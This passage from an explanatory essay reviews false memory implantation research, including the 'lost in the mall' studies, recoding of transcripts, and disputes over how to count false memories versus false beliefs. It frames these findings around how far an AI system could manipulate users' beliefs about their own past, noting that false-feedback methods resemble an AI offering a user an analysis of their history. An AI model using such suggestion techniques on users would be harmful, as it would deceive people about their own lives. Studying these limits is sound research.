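# What False Memory Research Implies About Ceilings on AI Manipulation of Personal Belief

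## Implanted memories and the question they raise about AI

A false memory is the experience of remembering an event that did not happen, together with the belief that it did. Psychologists have studied the errors of ordinary memory since at least the 1930s, and in the 1990s some of them began to produce false memories on purpose. In a typical memory implantation experiment, a researcher invents an event from a volunteer's childhood, presents it as something a parent or sibling has reported, and asks the volunteer over several sessions to remember it. Many volunteers never remember the event, but a sizeable minority do, and some of them add details that nobody suggested.

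The experiments grew out of a dispute about psychotherapy and the courts. They are also relevant to AI, because people now talk about their lives with AI systems, and an implantation study measures how far one party to a conversation can change what the other believes about their own past.

### Remembering as reconstruction

Someone who recalls a childhood holiday puts the scene together from fragments of that holiday, bits of other holidays and general knowledge of what holidays are like. Memory does not work like a video recorder, as Schacter noted in *Memory Sins in Applied Settings* (2022). In 1932 the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described remembering as "an affair of construction" more than of reproduction, a phrase the philosopher Marya Schechtman quotes in a paper on memory and the self. Schechtman (2026), in *Defending the narrative self*, gives the harmless example of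 a person who vividly remembers stopping at a diner with great pie on a road trip but gets the colour of the rental car wrong.

Some of the evidence that people reconstruct memories comes from patients with impaired memory for particular episodes, who also have trouble imagining future events. Brain scans show a large overlap between the regions active in remembering and in imagining the future. Some researchers conclude that the brain has one general system for building scenes, whether the events happened, might happen or never did. On this view, many memory errors are a by-product of a useful process, because a summary of twenty similar mornings often guides action better than an exact replay of one.

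The reconstructive nature of memory explains how false memories are possible, but not how often they occur. *Regaining Consensus on the Reliability of Memory* defends the older view that memory is malleable but essentially reliable, and disputes the claim that false memories of childhood events are easy to implant.

If remembering and imagining use the same machinery, people need some way to tell real memories from imagined ones. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for judging whether something in the mind came from experience, imagination or another person. Johnson and Mitchell, in the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, give the everyday example of deciding whether one took one's medication or only thought about taking it. Suppose a woman has a clear mental image of the pill in her hand. The image might come from ten minutes ago, from yesterday, or from when she reminded herself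 on the stairs to take it. She has to infer its origin from its features. Memories of real events tend to include more detail about sights, sounds and places, while memories of imagined events tend to include more traces of the effort of thinking. If she remembers the taste of the water, she will probably conclude that she took the pill.

People usually make this judgement quickly and without noticing. They can also check more slowly. For example, someone may vividly remember Frank talking at a party, then recall that he was out of town that week. Errors are more common when the possible sources are similar, attention is divided, or the person applies a lax standard. Johnson and Mitchell stress that the same process produces both right and wrong attributions, so a mistake may not feel like one.

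For years, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had a visual memory of someone trying to kidnap him when he was an infant. His nanny eventually confessed that she had made the story up and felt guilty about keeping the watch she had received as a reward. Piaget supposed that he had heard the story as a child from his parents, who believed it, and had formed the visual memory from it.

### From altered details to a dispute about whole events

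In the 1970s Elizabeth Loftus, an American psychologist, started to study how misleading information affects people's memories of events they have witnessed. *Creating False Memories* (Loftus, 1997) describes an experiment in which participants watched a simulated car accident at an intersection with a stop sign. The researchers then suggested to half of them that it had been a yield sign. When asked later what they had seen, these participants tended to say a yield sign, while the others were much more accurate. Psychologists call this distortion the misinformation effect. By 1997 Loftus and her students had run more than 200 such experiments with over 20,000 people, some of whom recalled a conspicuous barn in a landscape that had contained no buildings.

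The participants in these studies had all watched an event on film or slides, and the suggestion altered one detail of it. The experimenter knew exactly what they had seen. The studies left open whether suggestion could create a memory of an entire event that never happened, and by the early 1990s that question mattered a great deal outside the laboratory.

Some therapists of that period believed that the mind can push a traumatic experience out of awareness, a process called repression, and that treatment could bring the memory back. Patients began to recover memories of childhood abuse that they had not been aware of before therapy, and some accused their families. In 1989 Washington State let people sue within three years of remembering the abuse, and 18 other states passed similar laws over the next three years. In 1990 a California jury convicted a man of a 1969 murder, mainly on the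 evidence of his daughter, who said her memory of it had returned two decades later. A federal court later overturned the conviction.

In *The Reality of Repressed Memories*, Loftus (1993) accepted that child abuse is common but questioned the memories that surfaced in treatment. Survey estimates of the share of abused patients who had at some time forgotten the abuse ranged from 18% to 59%. She attributed this spread partly to the wording of the questions and partly to what therapists might have led their clients to expect. She also collected cases in which therapists plainly suggested abuse. In one, a therapist told a private investigator posing as a patient with nightmares, on her third visit, that she was an incest survivor. In other cases, physical evidence contradicted the memory. One woman came to remember in counselling that her father had twice made her pregnant, but a medical examination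 found that she had never been pregnant.

Psychologists still call the ensuing dispute the "memory wars." In August 1995, the American Psychological Association took a middle position in *Questions and answers about memories of childhood abuse*. It said that people can forget early abuse and remember it later, though rarely, and that people can also construct convincing memories of events that never occurred. It added that nobody can tell the two apart without corroboration. That position has held up. In *Tilting at Windmills* (2020), Brewin, who has often disagreed with Loftus, likewise describes a settled consensus that recovered memories may be genuine, false or a mixture.

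In the early 1990s, critics of false-memory research reasonably objected that the experiments had changed only trivial details, and that nobody had shown a whole event could be put into a person's mind. Loftus had anecdotes such as Piaget's, and some studies in which people came to believe that loud noises had woken them one night the week before. To answer the critics, she needed an invented event that would have been somewhat frightening if it had happened, and that an ethics committee could accept.

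### Lost in the mall

In the first attempt, an older brother, Jim, falsely told 14-year-old Chris that he had got lost in a shopping mall in Spokane, Washington, at the age of five, and that an old man had found him crying. Chris wrote about this story and three true ones every day for five days. On the second day he recalled his fear of never seeing his family again, and a few weeks later he described the man's glasses and balding head. He rated the clarity of his memories on a scale from 1 to 11, giving the true events 1, 10 and 5, and the false one 8. When he learned that one of the four stories was false, he guessed that it was one of the true ones. His mother went through the same procedure and never remembered the false event.

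One boy's case is weak evidence about other people. In *The Formation of False Memories*, Loftus and Pickrell (1995) turned the demonstration into a study with 24 participants, 21 of them women, aged 18 to 53. University students recruited each participant along with a parent, sibling or other close relative who knew about the participant's childhood. The relative, who served as the informant, supplied three true events from when the participant was between four and six, avoiding family legends and anything painful. The informant also described where the family used to shop and who went along, and confirmed that the participant had not got lost in a mall at about that age.

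The researchers used these details to write the false story. In every version, the child was lost for a long time, cried, received help from an elderly woman and rejoined the family. The other details were tailored to the participant. One participant read that she had run ahead in the Bremerton K-Mart to be first in line for a blueberry ICEE, and that a relative had found her crying to an elderly Chinese woman.

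The participants then received a booklet by post with four one-paragraph stories, all supposedly from the relative, with the false one always third. They wrote down what they remembered of each event, or that they did not remember it. Researchers interviewed them one to two weeks after the booklet, in person or by telephone, and again one to two weeks later. The interviewers were friendly and pressed for details. They encouraged participants to keep thinking about the events between sessions and asked them not to discuss the events with anyone. At the end of the second interview, the researchers debriefed the participants, explaining the deception and asking each to guess which event was invented.

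Participants remembered something about 49 of the 72 true events (68%). In the booklet, seven of the 24 participants remembered the false event fully or partially. One withdrew her claim at the first interview, leaving six (25%), and the number was the same at the second. The researchers decided who counted as remembering based on what participants wrote and said. They counted partial memories, including speculation about how and when the event might have happened.

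Participants described the false memories more briefly than the true ones and rated them as less clear. The seven people who accepted the false story in the booklet used an average of 138 words for a true event and about 50 for the false one. Five participants gave usable clarity ratings on a ten-point scale. Their ratings for true events averaged 6.3 at both interviews, while those for the false event rose from 2.8 to 3.6. At the debriefing, 19 of the 24 participants correctly picked out the false event, but some did so by elimination. One woman reasoned that the other three stories had certainly happened, so the false one had to be the mall, but she still insisted that she remembered walking around the dressing rooms without her mother.

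Loftus and Pickrell explain the result as a failure of source monitoring. At first the participant knows the story came from a relative. Over the following weeks, the participant gradually forgets this and comes to associate the story with real memories of malls and other stories about lost children. When the interviewer asks again, an image of a frightened child in a shop comes easily to mind, and the participant mistakes it for a memory.

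Many children do get lost in shops, so the participants may have been remembering a real occasion that the relative had forgotten. Loftus and Pickrell replied that they had asked about one particular place, with particular people and a particular rescuer. The reply has some force, but the worry is reasonable. When Murphy, Dawson and colleagues repeated the study in Ireland (*Lost in the Mall Again*, 2023), they had to turn away 63 people, about a third of everyone who started, because their informants thought they might really have got lost in a shopping centre. Implantation studies rely on an informant's memory to establish that the event never happened, and that memory is fallible too.

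Loftus and Pickrell called their study an "existence proof" and made no claim about what percentage of people such a procedure could mislead. Their caution was justified, because the 24 participants were not a random sample, and even if they had been, a standard 95% confidence interval around six in 24 would run from roughly 12% to 45%. Later experiments, which used different events and different rules for counting false memories, have reported rates from 20% to 70%. Most introductory psychology textbooks nonetheless give the original 25%, and expert witnesses have cited the study in prominent trials.

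### Persuasion, manipulation and ceilings

Persuasion means changing what someone believes through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. It includes both a teacher explaining why the seasons change and a researcher implanting a memory. Manipulation is the unfair kind of persuasion, which uses means that bypass or exploit someone's judgement, such as deception.

Researchers who study AI systems make a similar distinction. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which the persuader's goals are transparent and the attempt succeeds only if the evidence withstands the other person's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead defines manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and describes the boundary with legitimate influence as hard to draw.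 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses tactics including gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on someone else's.

The mall study counts as manipulation on either definition, even if its purpose was harmless. Participants had agreed to take part in research on childhood memory, but the story worked only because they did not know a researcher had written it. The recovered-memory cases are harder to classify because many of the therapists believed what they were suggesting, so they were not deceiving anyone. Their patients were still poorly placed to judge the suggestion.

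A ceiling is the most that any available procedure could achieve, which may be more than anyone has measured. The record for running a mile is a measurement, and we would need further assumptions to infer the ceiling, which is the fastest mile a human could possibly run. The figure of six people in 24 is also a measurement. It records the effect of one paragraph in a booklet and two interviews in the early 1990s.

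Persuading someone to remember an invented childhood event looks like a hard case of manipulation, because people were present for their own lives and should be hard to mislead about them. If researchers succeed with only a minority of people, even when a relative appears to vouch for the event, does their success rate mark a limit on how much an AI system could change people's beliefs about themselves?

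## The difference between believing an event happened and remembering it

We need to know what researchers counted as success before we infer a limit from a success rate. Two people can leave an implantation study equally convinced that they once got lost in a shop. One pictures the aisles and an old woman, while the other remembers nothing and takes her mother's word for it. Both hold a false belief, but only the first has a false memory. A limit on how often people form false memories therefore does not necessarily apply to false beliefs.

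### Belief without memory, and memory without belief

Suppose a man's mother tells him that he rode a donkey at a fair when he was four. He might first consider whether this is plausible, both for small children in general and for him in particular. Belief in occurrence is the further judgement that the ride took place. Recollection is the experience of reliving it, usually with images and sometimes with sounds and feelings. He can also be more or less confident in the recollection, depending on how far he thinks his mental image records the ride itself. This confidence is easy to confuse with belief in the event. If the family has a photograph of the ride, he may be certain that it happened and picture the donkey clearly, but still suspect that his mental image comes from the photograph.

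People commonly believe that an event happened to them without remembering it. Everyone believes they were born, but nobody remembers it, as Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*. Most of what adults know about their first two years likewise comes from parents, documents and photographs.

People can also vividly remember an event that they don't believe happened, which psychologists call a non-believed memory. *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them* (Burnell, Nash and colleagues, 2022) describes a man who remembered a piece of metal flying into his eye during home renovations, and doctors telling him that they could not remove it. A few years later a doctor told him there was no metal in his eye, and he realised that neither the accident nor the earlier visit had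 happened. Piaget's kidnapping memory became a non-believed memory when his nanny confessed to inventing the story.

It is not especially rare to remember an event that one no longer believes happened. Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, cite a survey of 1,593 undergraduates by Giuliana Mazzoni and colleagues, in which nearly a quarter reported such a memory. These students most often stopped believing in the event because someone told them it had not happened. They rated these memories about as visually detailed and emotionally rich as their ordinary ones.

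Clark and colleagues later produced non-believed memories in the laboratory. Twenty participants sat opposite a researcher and copied simple actions, such as clapping or saluting, on camera. Two days later they watched a video doctored to show them observing two more actions, which the researcher had filmed after they left. Since they had copied every action they observed, the video implied that they had performed these two as well. On 8-point scales, the participants' belief that they had performed the fake actions averaged 5.9, and their memory of doing so averaged 5.8. About four hours later, the researchers told them which clips were fake. Belief fell to 2.6, about the same as for actions that nobody had performed or suggested. Memory fell only to 3.7, compared with 2.6 for memory of the unsuggested actions.

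The sample was tiny, the events were trivial, and an average of 3.7 suggests a fairly faint memory. But a similar split between memory and belief appeared with a whole childhood event. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) questioned participants in the Irish replication of the mall study after telling them the researchers had invented the story. Thirteen said they still remembered getting lost, but nine of them no longer believed it had happened.

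Belief and recollection also rest on different evidence. In research that Brewin and Andrews (2016) review in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, sensory detail and emotion predicted how strongly people recollected an event, but not whether they believed it had happened. Plausibility predicted belief strongly and recollection only weakly. One of the few Irish participants who still believed the mall story after the debriefing said it was "the type of thing that would have happened."

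In experiments on plausibility, researchers told people that a childhood procedure such as an enema had been very common when they were young. This made them more willing to believe they might have had one, but they did not start to remember it. So a persuader can change what people believe about their past by making an event seem likely, without giving them a mental image of it.

### From a suggestion to a memory

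*Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) summarises psychologists' main accounts of how a suggestion turns into a memory, all of which start from plausibility. In Hyman and Kleinknecht's account, a person must accept that the event is plausible, construct an image or story of it, and then make a source monitoring error. For example, a participant in the mall study might picture herself crying in the toy aisle and later mistake the image for a memory.

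Mazzoni, Loftus and Kirsch made belief a separate step in forming a false memory. The participant must come to think that she probably did get lost before she will interpret her image of the toy aisle as a memory. Their account therefore allows for people who believe the event happened but have no images of it. Hyman and Kleinknecht's account has no separate step for these people.

Scoboria, working with Mazzoni, Kirsch and Relyea, turned the idea into something they could test. They proposed that the judgements are nested: people believe whatever they remember, and find plausible whatever they believe, but not the other way round. If so, someone who rates the same event on all three counts should give ratings in the order

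plausibility ≥ belief ≥ memory.

In a study by Clark and colleagues, participants rated their belief in, and memory of, ten events that might have happened to them in childhood. The belief rating was at least as high as the memory rating 95.7% of the time.

The other 4.3% could have been careless answers, but non-believed memories are real, so the nesting cannot be a strict rule. It may still describe how most memories form. Piaget believed in the kidnapping for years, and when the nanny confessed, he stopped believing in it but kept the image. The test is also limited because ratings collected at one moment do not show which judgement came first. A person might believe in an event because an image of it feels like a memory, which would reverse the order that Mazzoni, Loftus and Kirsch proposed.

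Brewin and Andrews ask what a researcher would need to observe before calling something a memory. Adapting an older scheme by the psychologist William Brewer, they separate autobiographical belief, recollective experience and memory confidence. A full memory, true or false, requires a recollective experience that the person is confident is accurate. If a study does not demonstrate that confidence, they call the memory partial. They needed these distinctions because researchers had measured quite different things and called them all false memories.

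### When "I remember" means "I believe"

Most people use the word "remember" less carefully than psychologists do. Brewin and Andrews cite a study in which Smeets and colleagues asked people about film of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. No such film exists, yet about two thirds of the participants appeared to say they remembered it. When the researchers questioned them in more detail, 80% of those statements turned out to express a belief rather than a recollection. That leaves about 13% of participants reporting a recollection, so the two-thirds figure overstates recollection about fivefold.

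Scoboria and colleagues compare "I remember" to "I confess", because a volunteer may claim to remember in order to be a good participant, just as a suspect may confess to satisfy the police. So they treat the phrase as a starting point and also check the transcript for signs of remembering, such as mental imagery, emotion and details that go beyond the suggestion.

Ratings on a scale can also mislead. In some experiments, belief ratings for an event rose even among participants who later said they were positive it had not happened. Someone who moves from 1 to 2 on an 8-point scale has changed her answer but still does not believe the event happened. Much of the evidence on weaker forms of suggestion consists of small shifts like this.

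### Imagination inflation and false feedback

Besides implantation, researchers have used two milder procedures that do not involve a relative's testimony. In an imagination inflation study, participants rate a list of childhood events, such as getting stuck in a tree or breaking a window with their hand, from 1 ("definitely did not happen") to 8 ("definitely did happen"). The experimenter picks events they rated as unlikely, guides them through imagining some of these in detail, and later asks them to rate the whole list again. "Inflation" is the extra rise in belief for the events they imagined, compared with those they did not.

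Brewin and Andrews found 19 datasets from studies of whether imagining an event makes people more likely to believe it happened. In the earliest, by Maryanne Garry and colleagues, 38 students raised their likelihood ratings for 34% of the unlikely events they had imagined and 25% of those they had not. Of the 17 datasets with a valid statistical test, 11 showed a significant effect of imagination on belief. Fourteen datasets reported average ratings before and after. In 13 of these, the average rose by a point or less and stayed in the lower half of the scale. Heaps and Nash, for example, recorded a rise of 0.44 points for imagined events and 0.18 for the others. After a shift of that size, people still think the event probably did not happen, so some psychologists prefer to say that imagination weakens disbelief.

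Even this small effect might have come from real memories, since imagining a childhood event could remind someone of a true one. This probably explains the one large exception. Sharman and Barnier found that average belief in negative events rose from 1.86 to 5.50 when participants had imagined them, but also from 1.82 to 3.72 when they had not. Their list included giving someone a gift for no special reason, which most people have done and few would recall straight away. Mazzoni and Memon ruled out true memories for one event by asking participants to imagine having a skin sample removed from the little finger, a procedure that doctors had not used in their country. Belief still rose by less than half a point, but the result is hard to interpret because the statistical analysis combined this event with the extraction of a milk tooth. Brewin and Andrews conclude that real memories may still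 account for part of the effect, though probably not much of it where the listed events are rare and specific, such as breaking a window by hand.

Averages can also hide a few people who change their minds completely. In the study by Garry and colleagues, ratings jumped to 8 for six of the 112 imagined events (roughly 5%) and two of the 119 that were not imagined (roughly 2%), a comparison based on only eight events. Such counts would be more useful than averages for estimating what suggestion can do to the most susceptible people, but other researchers have rarely reported them.

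*Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* (Nash, Wade, Loftus and two colleagues, 2016) objects to the way Brewin and Andrews used imagination inflation studies. The paper correctly notes that these studies usually aim to measure how much imagining an event raises people's confidence that it happened, not to create false memories. Brewin and Andrews had said much the same in their review. The studies are therefore poor evidence that false memories are rare. They are equally poor evidence for the claim, which Brewin and Andrews quote from a psychology textbook, that merely imagining a fictional past can produce memories of it.

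False feedback is somewhat stronger. Participants answer questionnaires about their childhood. They then receive a report, supposedly from a computer program or a psychotherapist, saying they probably had a particular experience or preference when they were young, and rate the event again. Because no relative vouches for the story, this procedure is closer to what an AI system could do by offering a user an analysis of their past than implantation is.

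False feedback clearly raised belief in 13 of the 15 datasets that compared average ratings with those of a control group. Brewin and Andrews give the size of the change for 19 datasets. The largest average increase was under one point in four of them, between one and two points in seven, and more than two points in eight. In six of those last eight, researchers also had participants imagine the event. Average ratings mostly stayed on the "did not happen" side of the scale. But researchers classed between 18% and 53% of the participants who received the feedback as "believers", and average belief among them sometimes reached 6.5 out of 8.

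Whether people believed or remembered a suggested event depended heavily on the event. Participants who were told that they had once been sick from eating chocolate chip cookies believed it slightly less than before. Suggestions about asparagus worked much better. In one study of 73 students, 28% of those who read that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it said they remembered this, compared with 6% of the control group. When Berkowitz and colleagues suggested that the Disney character Pluto had licked participants' ears at a theme park, only 2% to 3% claimed to remember it, while 27% to 37% said they believed it without remembering it. There are no matching figures for people who received no such suggestion, so some participants may have believed it already.

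It is hard to say how many of the asparagus memories were false. Some of the students may really have enjoyed their first asparagus, and most of these studies asked people only to choose between "memory" and "belief" on a form. The changes in belief are better established, and in a few experiments they came with small changes in what participants ate.

### Classifying one answer

Memory and belief can be hard to tell apart even in implantation studies, which usually record what people say at length. In an interview that Murphy and colleagues published from the Irish replication, the participant had remembered nothing about getting lost in the Market Cross shopping centre when the researcher first asked. By the second interview, they had images "like snapshots" of running down the stairs into a shop, noticing that Mom was not there, and staying with a kind old woman who had grey hair and a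 navy skirt. They did not think they had been upset and had no idea how old they had been. They said they "obviously" had been reunited with their mother, but they did not remember it.

A loose rule would count this as a false memory. Murphy and colleagues required only a minor element of memory for a partial memory, though they excluded pure speculation. The snapshots easily meet that requirement, and the navy skirt adds a detail to the standard story, which mentioned only an elderly lady.

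A strict rule gives a different result. Drouin and colleagues describe a later reanalysis in which Andrews and Brewin checked the Irish transcripts for six core details of the suggested story. Checking this answer for the same six details gives the following results.

| Core detail | What the participant said |
|---|---|
| Lost for a long time | Noticed that Mom was missing, but did not say for how long |
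| Crying | Did not think they were upset |
| In a large shop or mall | Remembered |
| Helped by an elderly woman | Remembered |
| Reunited with family | Inferred, not remembered |
| Age at the time | Not remembered |

Only two of the six parts of the story are clearly present, so the answer would fail a rule that requires most of the story. It probably also wouldn't qualify as a full memory under Brewin and Andrews' framework, because the participant keeps saying "I feel like" and finds it weird that the details have come back.

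At the end of the second interview, all participants were asked whether they remembered the event, and those who said no were asked whether they believed it had happened. Murphy and colleagues do not give this person's reply alongside the extract, and it is hard to infer from the totals. Coders judged that 43 of the 123 participants had at least a partial memory by that stage, but only 17 participants said they remembered, so at least 26 of those 43 said they did not. Another 64 participants said they had no memory of getting lost but believed it had happened. By the participants' own account, false belief without memory was therefore almost four times as common as false memory.

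## How often implanted memories take hold, and why the counts differ

Implantation studies report different rates partly because their experiments differ. In one small study nobody came to remember an invented enema, while suggestions of a hot air balloon ride have often worked. Researchers also count false memories differently, so two studies can report quite different rates even if their participants said much the same things.

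Two research groups have tried to work out an average anyway. One recoded all the original transcripts using the same rules. The other sorted the published figures by how strict each study's criteria were for counting a report as a memory.

### Recoding 423 transcripts

Scoboria and colleagues asked researchers in four countries for the final-session transcripts of their published implantation studies. They obtained them from eight studies with 423 participants, mostly undergraduates and mostly women. The original researchers had told these participants that as children they had, for example, ridden in a hot air balloon, got into trouble with a teacher, or spilled a punch bowl over the bride's parents at a wedding.

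Averaging the published rates would have mixed incompatible definitions. In one earlier study, remembering meant recalling any specific detail not in the suggested story. In another, participants had a clear memory only if they reported the suggested event, spilling punch, elaborated on it consistently and said it was a memory. Scoboria and colleagues therefore wrote a new scoring scheme with seven features: saying that one remembers, accepting the suggestion, elaborating beyond it, having sensory images, telling a coherent story, showing emotion, and not rejecting the event at the end. A separate pair of raters scored each feature, so a rater impressed by someone's vivid images did not also judge whether that person accepted the story.

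The final definition used only four of the features. Raters scored acceptance from 0 (outright rejection) to 3 (complete acceptance), and scored elaboration and imagery as minimal, moderate or high, where moderate imagery meant about two to four images. Anyone who said at the end that they had no memory of the event was not counted as having one, however vivid their description.

| Category | What the transcript had to show | People | Share |
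|---|---|---|---|
| Robust false memory | High acceptance, at least moderate elaboration and imagery | 47 | 11.1% |
| Full false memory | Moderate acceptance, at least moderate elaboration and imagery | 46 | 10.8% |
| Partial false memory | At least moderate acceptance, some elaboration and some imagery | 36 | 8.5% |
| Accepted only | Some acceptance, but too little else for a memory | 97 | 23.0% |
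| Rejected | A vivid description, but the person denied having a memory | 44 | 10.4% |
| No memory | No acceptance of the suggestion | 153 | 36.2% |

The robust, full and partial categories add up to the headline rate of 30.4%. Scoboria and colleagues used the remaining features, along with participants' own ratings, to check whether the categories made sense. Of the 93 people with a full or robust memory, 85 had explicitly said that they remembered the event, compared with only 13 of the 36 people with a partial memory. The partial group also gave low ratings for how far they were reliving the event and how far they remembered it instead of just knowing about it, much like the people who had merely accepted the story. Many "partial false memories" may therefore be beliefs with a mental picture attached. Excluding the whole partial category lowers the rate to 22%.

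Conversely, the 44 people who rejected the memory gave descriptions that looked like memories to an outside reader. A researcher who ignored their denials would have reported a rate of about 41%.

The transcripts were a poor guide to belief. In two of the eight studies, 116 participants also rated how strongly they believed the event had happened, from 1 to 8. The average was 4.7, and 28% chose 8. Average belief did not differ reliably between the six categories, even though one consisted of people whose transcripts showed no acceptance. People may not always voice their beliefs in an interview, or 116 people may be too few to divide six ways. Either way, the 23% in the "accepted only" row is not a reliable measure of how many people believed the event without remembering it.

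The 30.4% also depends on which experiments were pooled. The pool left out four published studies whose transcripts had been lost. These had 221 participants and reported an average rate of 39.5% by their own definitions. Some of the eight included studies had conditions that the researchers expected to produce few false memories, while the conditions that combined the most effective techniques produced a rate of 46%.

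### Brewin and Andrews' three averages

Brewin and Andrews worked from published results, not transcripts, and sorted the figures from 22 implantation datasets by three standards. On average, 47% of participants met the loosest standard, which is reporting any recollective experience of the event, including vague images and speculation. The average falls to 25% if we exclude images that participants did not take to be memories. An average of 15% met the strictest standard, a full memory, which also requires some evidence that the participant was confident in it.

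The averages for some recollection and for a full memory come from different sets of experiments, because most researchers did not report results at every level. Dividing one by the other therefore gives a misleading figure of about a third. The 15% comes from only eight of the 22 datasets, with 463 participants, and the experiments with the highest rates of recollection are not among them. In those eight, about 33% of participants had some recollection, so nearly half of these people had a full memory.

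Compared like this, the review and the mega-analysis give fairly similar results. Scoboria and colleagues found that about 41% of participants described the event vividly or remembered it to some extent, and 22% had at least a full memory. The figures from the eight datasets are 33% and 15%. Scoboria and colleagues still called the review an example of "what should not be done", partly because it averaged figures based on different definitions. Separately, they objected to treating 15% as a limit that holds outside the laboratory.

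Brewin and Andrews suspected that even 15% was too high. In one study, participants who the researchers said had a clear memory rated their confidence in it at only 2.6 out of 5. The study's published example of a clear memory was about the spilled punch bowl. By the second interview, the participant remembered a round table under a tree, with some drinks on it but probably no pitcher. They thought they had bumped the table and tipped the glasses onto someone. This could be a false memory of the suggested accident or a real memory of some other party.

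### The 70% result for invented crimes

In 2015 the psychologists Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported a much higher rate. In three interviews about a week apart, they asked 60 students about an event that had supposedly happened when the students were between 11 and 14. They told half of the students that they had committed a theft or an assault and had contact with the police, and the other half that they had experienced an emotional event such as a dog attack. The interviewers left long pauses, claimed to have additional information and got participants to picture the scene. Shaw and Porter classed 70% of the crime group as having rich false memories.

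Their criteria could not separate people who remembered the crime from people who had only been convinced of it. A participant had to report at least ten details by the third interview, including where the event took place and which friend was there. But someone who accepts a story and then imagines it for three weeks can easily supply ten details without remembering any of them. At the debriefing, the participant also had to say that they had believed the event happened and that they had forgotten it, which showed belief but not memory.

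Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek tested this by having new judges recode the transcripts, in work that Drouin and colleagues summarise. Using Shaw and Porter's criteria, the judges also arrived at 70%. They then applied two schemes that distinguish memories from beliefs, including the one from the mega-analysis. Under these schemes, only 26% to 30% of the crime group were classified as having a false memory. Another 43% had accepted the suggestion or described images of it without appearing to remember it. Together, these groups make up roughly the original 70%.

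Wade and her colleagues also asked more than 300 people online how confident they were that the speaker in a transcript was remembering the event. These readers did not know how the transcripts had been classified. In the first of two experiments, average confidence was 66 out of 100 for transcripts that counted as false memories under both the original scheme and a stricter one, and 17 for those that the stricter scheme had reclassified as beliefs. The gap was smaller in the second experiment, 52 against 22. Ordinary readers' judgments thus roughly matched the stricter scheme's division between memory and belief.

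According to Murphy and colleagues, Shaw replied that participants are best placed to define their own memories. This argument has some merit, because a coder has only a transcript. But it is an awkward defence of the 70% figure, because participants' average confidence in their memories was at most 2.86 on a seven-point scale, according to Brewin and Andrews. Shaw and Porter also had not tried to separate participants who remembered the event from those who only believed it had happened.

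Brewin and Andrews also wondered whether some participants had really committed the crimes they described. The published examples included minor scuffles, and in a large British survey almost half of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had committed at least one criminal act. The concern is fair for the scuffles, but parents would usually have known if the police had visited.

The recoded rate is also imprecise. The crime group had only 30 people, so a 95% confidence interval around 30% runs from about 17% to 48%. Still, the recoding removed the apparent outlier, and the remaining result matters for persuasion. After three interviews, roughly seven in ten students either remembered committing a crime or accepted that they had, although as far as their parents knew, they never had.

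### One experiment counted six ways

The Irish replication of the mall study shows the effect of counting rules most clearly, because Murphy and colleagues published their data and other researchers have counted the results again. The student researchers worked in pairs: one recruited a participant and a relative, and the other, who knew nothing about the participant's childhood, did the interviews by video. In a typical false story, the participant ran ahead to the sweets aisle of Dunnes Stores in Charleville. If participants recalled nothing, the interviewer might say, "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you."

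A different pair of students then coded each transcript, and one of the two lead researchers settled any disagreements. All of the coders were co-authors who knew the hypotheses. The team had said in advance that it would count any rate between 15% and 35% as a successful replication. The coders found a false memory in 15% of participants at the booklet stage, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second. The final figure was 43 people out of 123, or 34.96%, just below the upper limit of the team's range.

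The table shows six answers to the question of how many people the procedure affected by the second interview.

| What counts | Who judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the event, or believing it happened | Participants | 66% |
| Describing something one remembers | Mock jurors, reading 111 of the interviews | 39% |
| At least a partial memory | Murphy and colleagues' coders | 35% |
| Remembering the event | Participants | 14% |
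| A full memory | Murphy and colleagues' coders | 8% |
| A memory that survives three further tests | Andrews and Brewin | 4% |

Sampling error cannot explain these differences. A 95% confidence interval around the 35% runs from about 27% to 44%, but the rate ranges from 4% to 66% depending on which rule is used.

Greene and colleagues say they asked participants a yes-or-no question about remembering to let them "have the final say". Participants' answers were stricter than the coders' judgements for both true and false events, but the gap was much larger for the false event. Coders found a memory for 87% of the true events, and participants said they remembered 75%. For the false event, the rate was 35% by the coders' judgement and 14% by participants' own answers. A generally looser use of the word "memory" by the coders therefore doesn't fully explain the gap for the false event.

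Other ratings suggest that most of the 43 people had weak memories of the false event. They rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for the true events. Their stated willingness to testify in court that the event had happened averaged 3.5 for the false event and 6.7 for the true ones. Participants who themselves claimed to remember getting lost were more willing to testify, averaging 5.3 for the false event and 7.2 for the true ones.

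The true events may have been an unfairly high standard. Murphy and colleagues had asked relatives to avoid favourite family stories, but many of the stories they received seemed to be favourites anyway. A memory of an event that relatives have retold for years will be clearer than one formed three weeks ago.

The jury figure comes from 1,006 mock jurors who read extracts from the second interviews without any warning that some of the events might be false. They thought the speaker was remembering the false event in 39% of cases, and Murphy and colleagues conclude that implanted memories can convince observers. The jurors believed the event had happened in 70% of cases where the participant claimed to remember it, but also in 58% of cases where the participant claimed neither to remember nor to believe it. Most readers apparently assumed that an event discussed in an interview had taken place,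 so a claimed memory added only about 12 points. *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) adds that real jurors hear cross-examination and know that witnesses may be wrong.

### Six core details

The 4% comes from *Lost in the Mall?*, a reanalysis by Andrews and Brewin, the two psychologists who had produced the 15% estimate. They examined the 43 transcripts that the Irish coders had classed as false memories. They looked for the six core details of the suggested story, including the child's age and the particular shop, and recorded whether the participant explicitly recalled each one, recalled something different, was uncertain, did not recall it, or did not mention it.

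On average, participants explicitly recalled 1.47 of the six details. The ten people with full memories averaged 2.70, and the 33 with partial memories averaged 1.09. Andrews and Brewin wrote in Scientific American that nobody recalled all six, and Drouin and colleagues reported that nobody recalled more than four. Thirteen of the 43 people, all with partial memories, recalled none. Twenty-one did not explicitly recall even having been lost, including 20% of those with full memories and 58% of those with partial memories.

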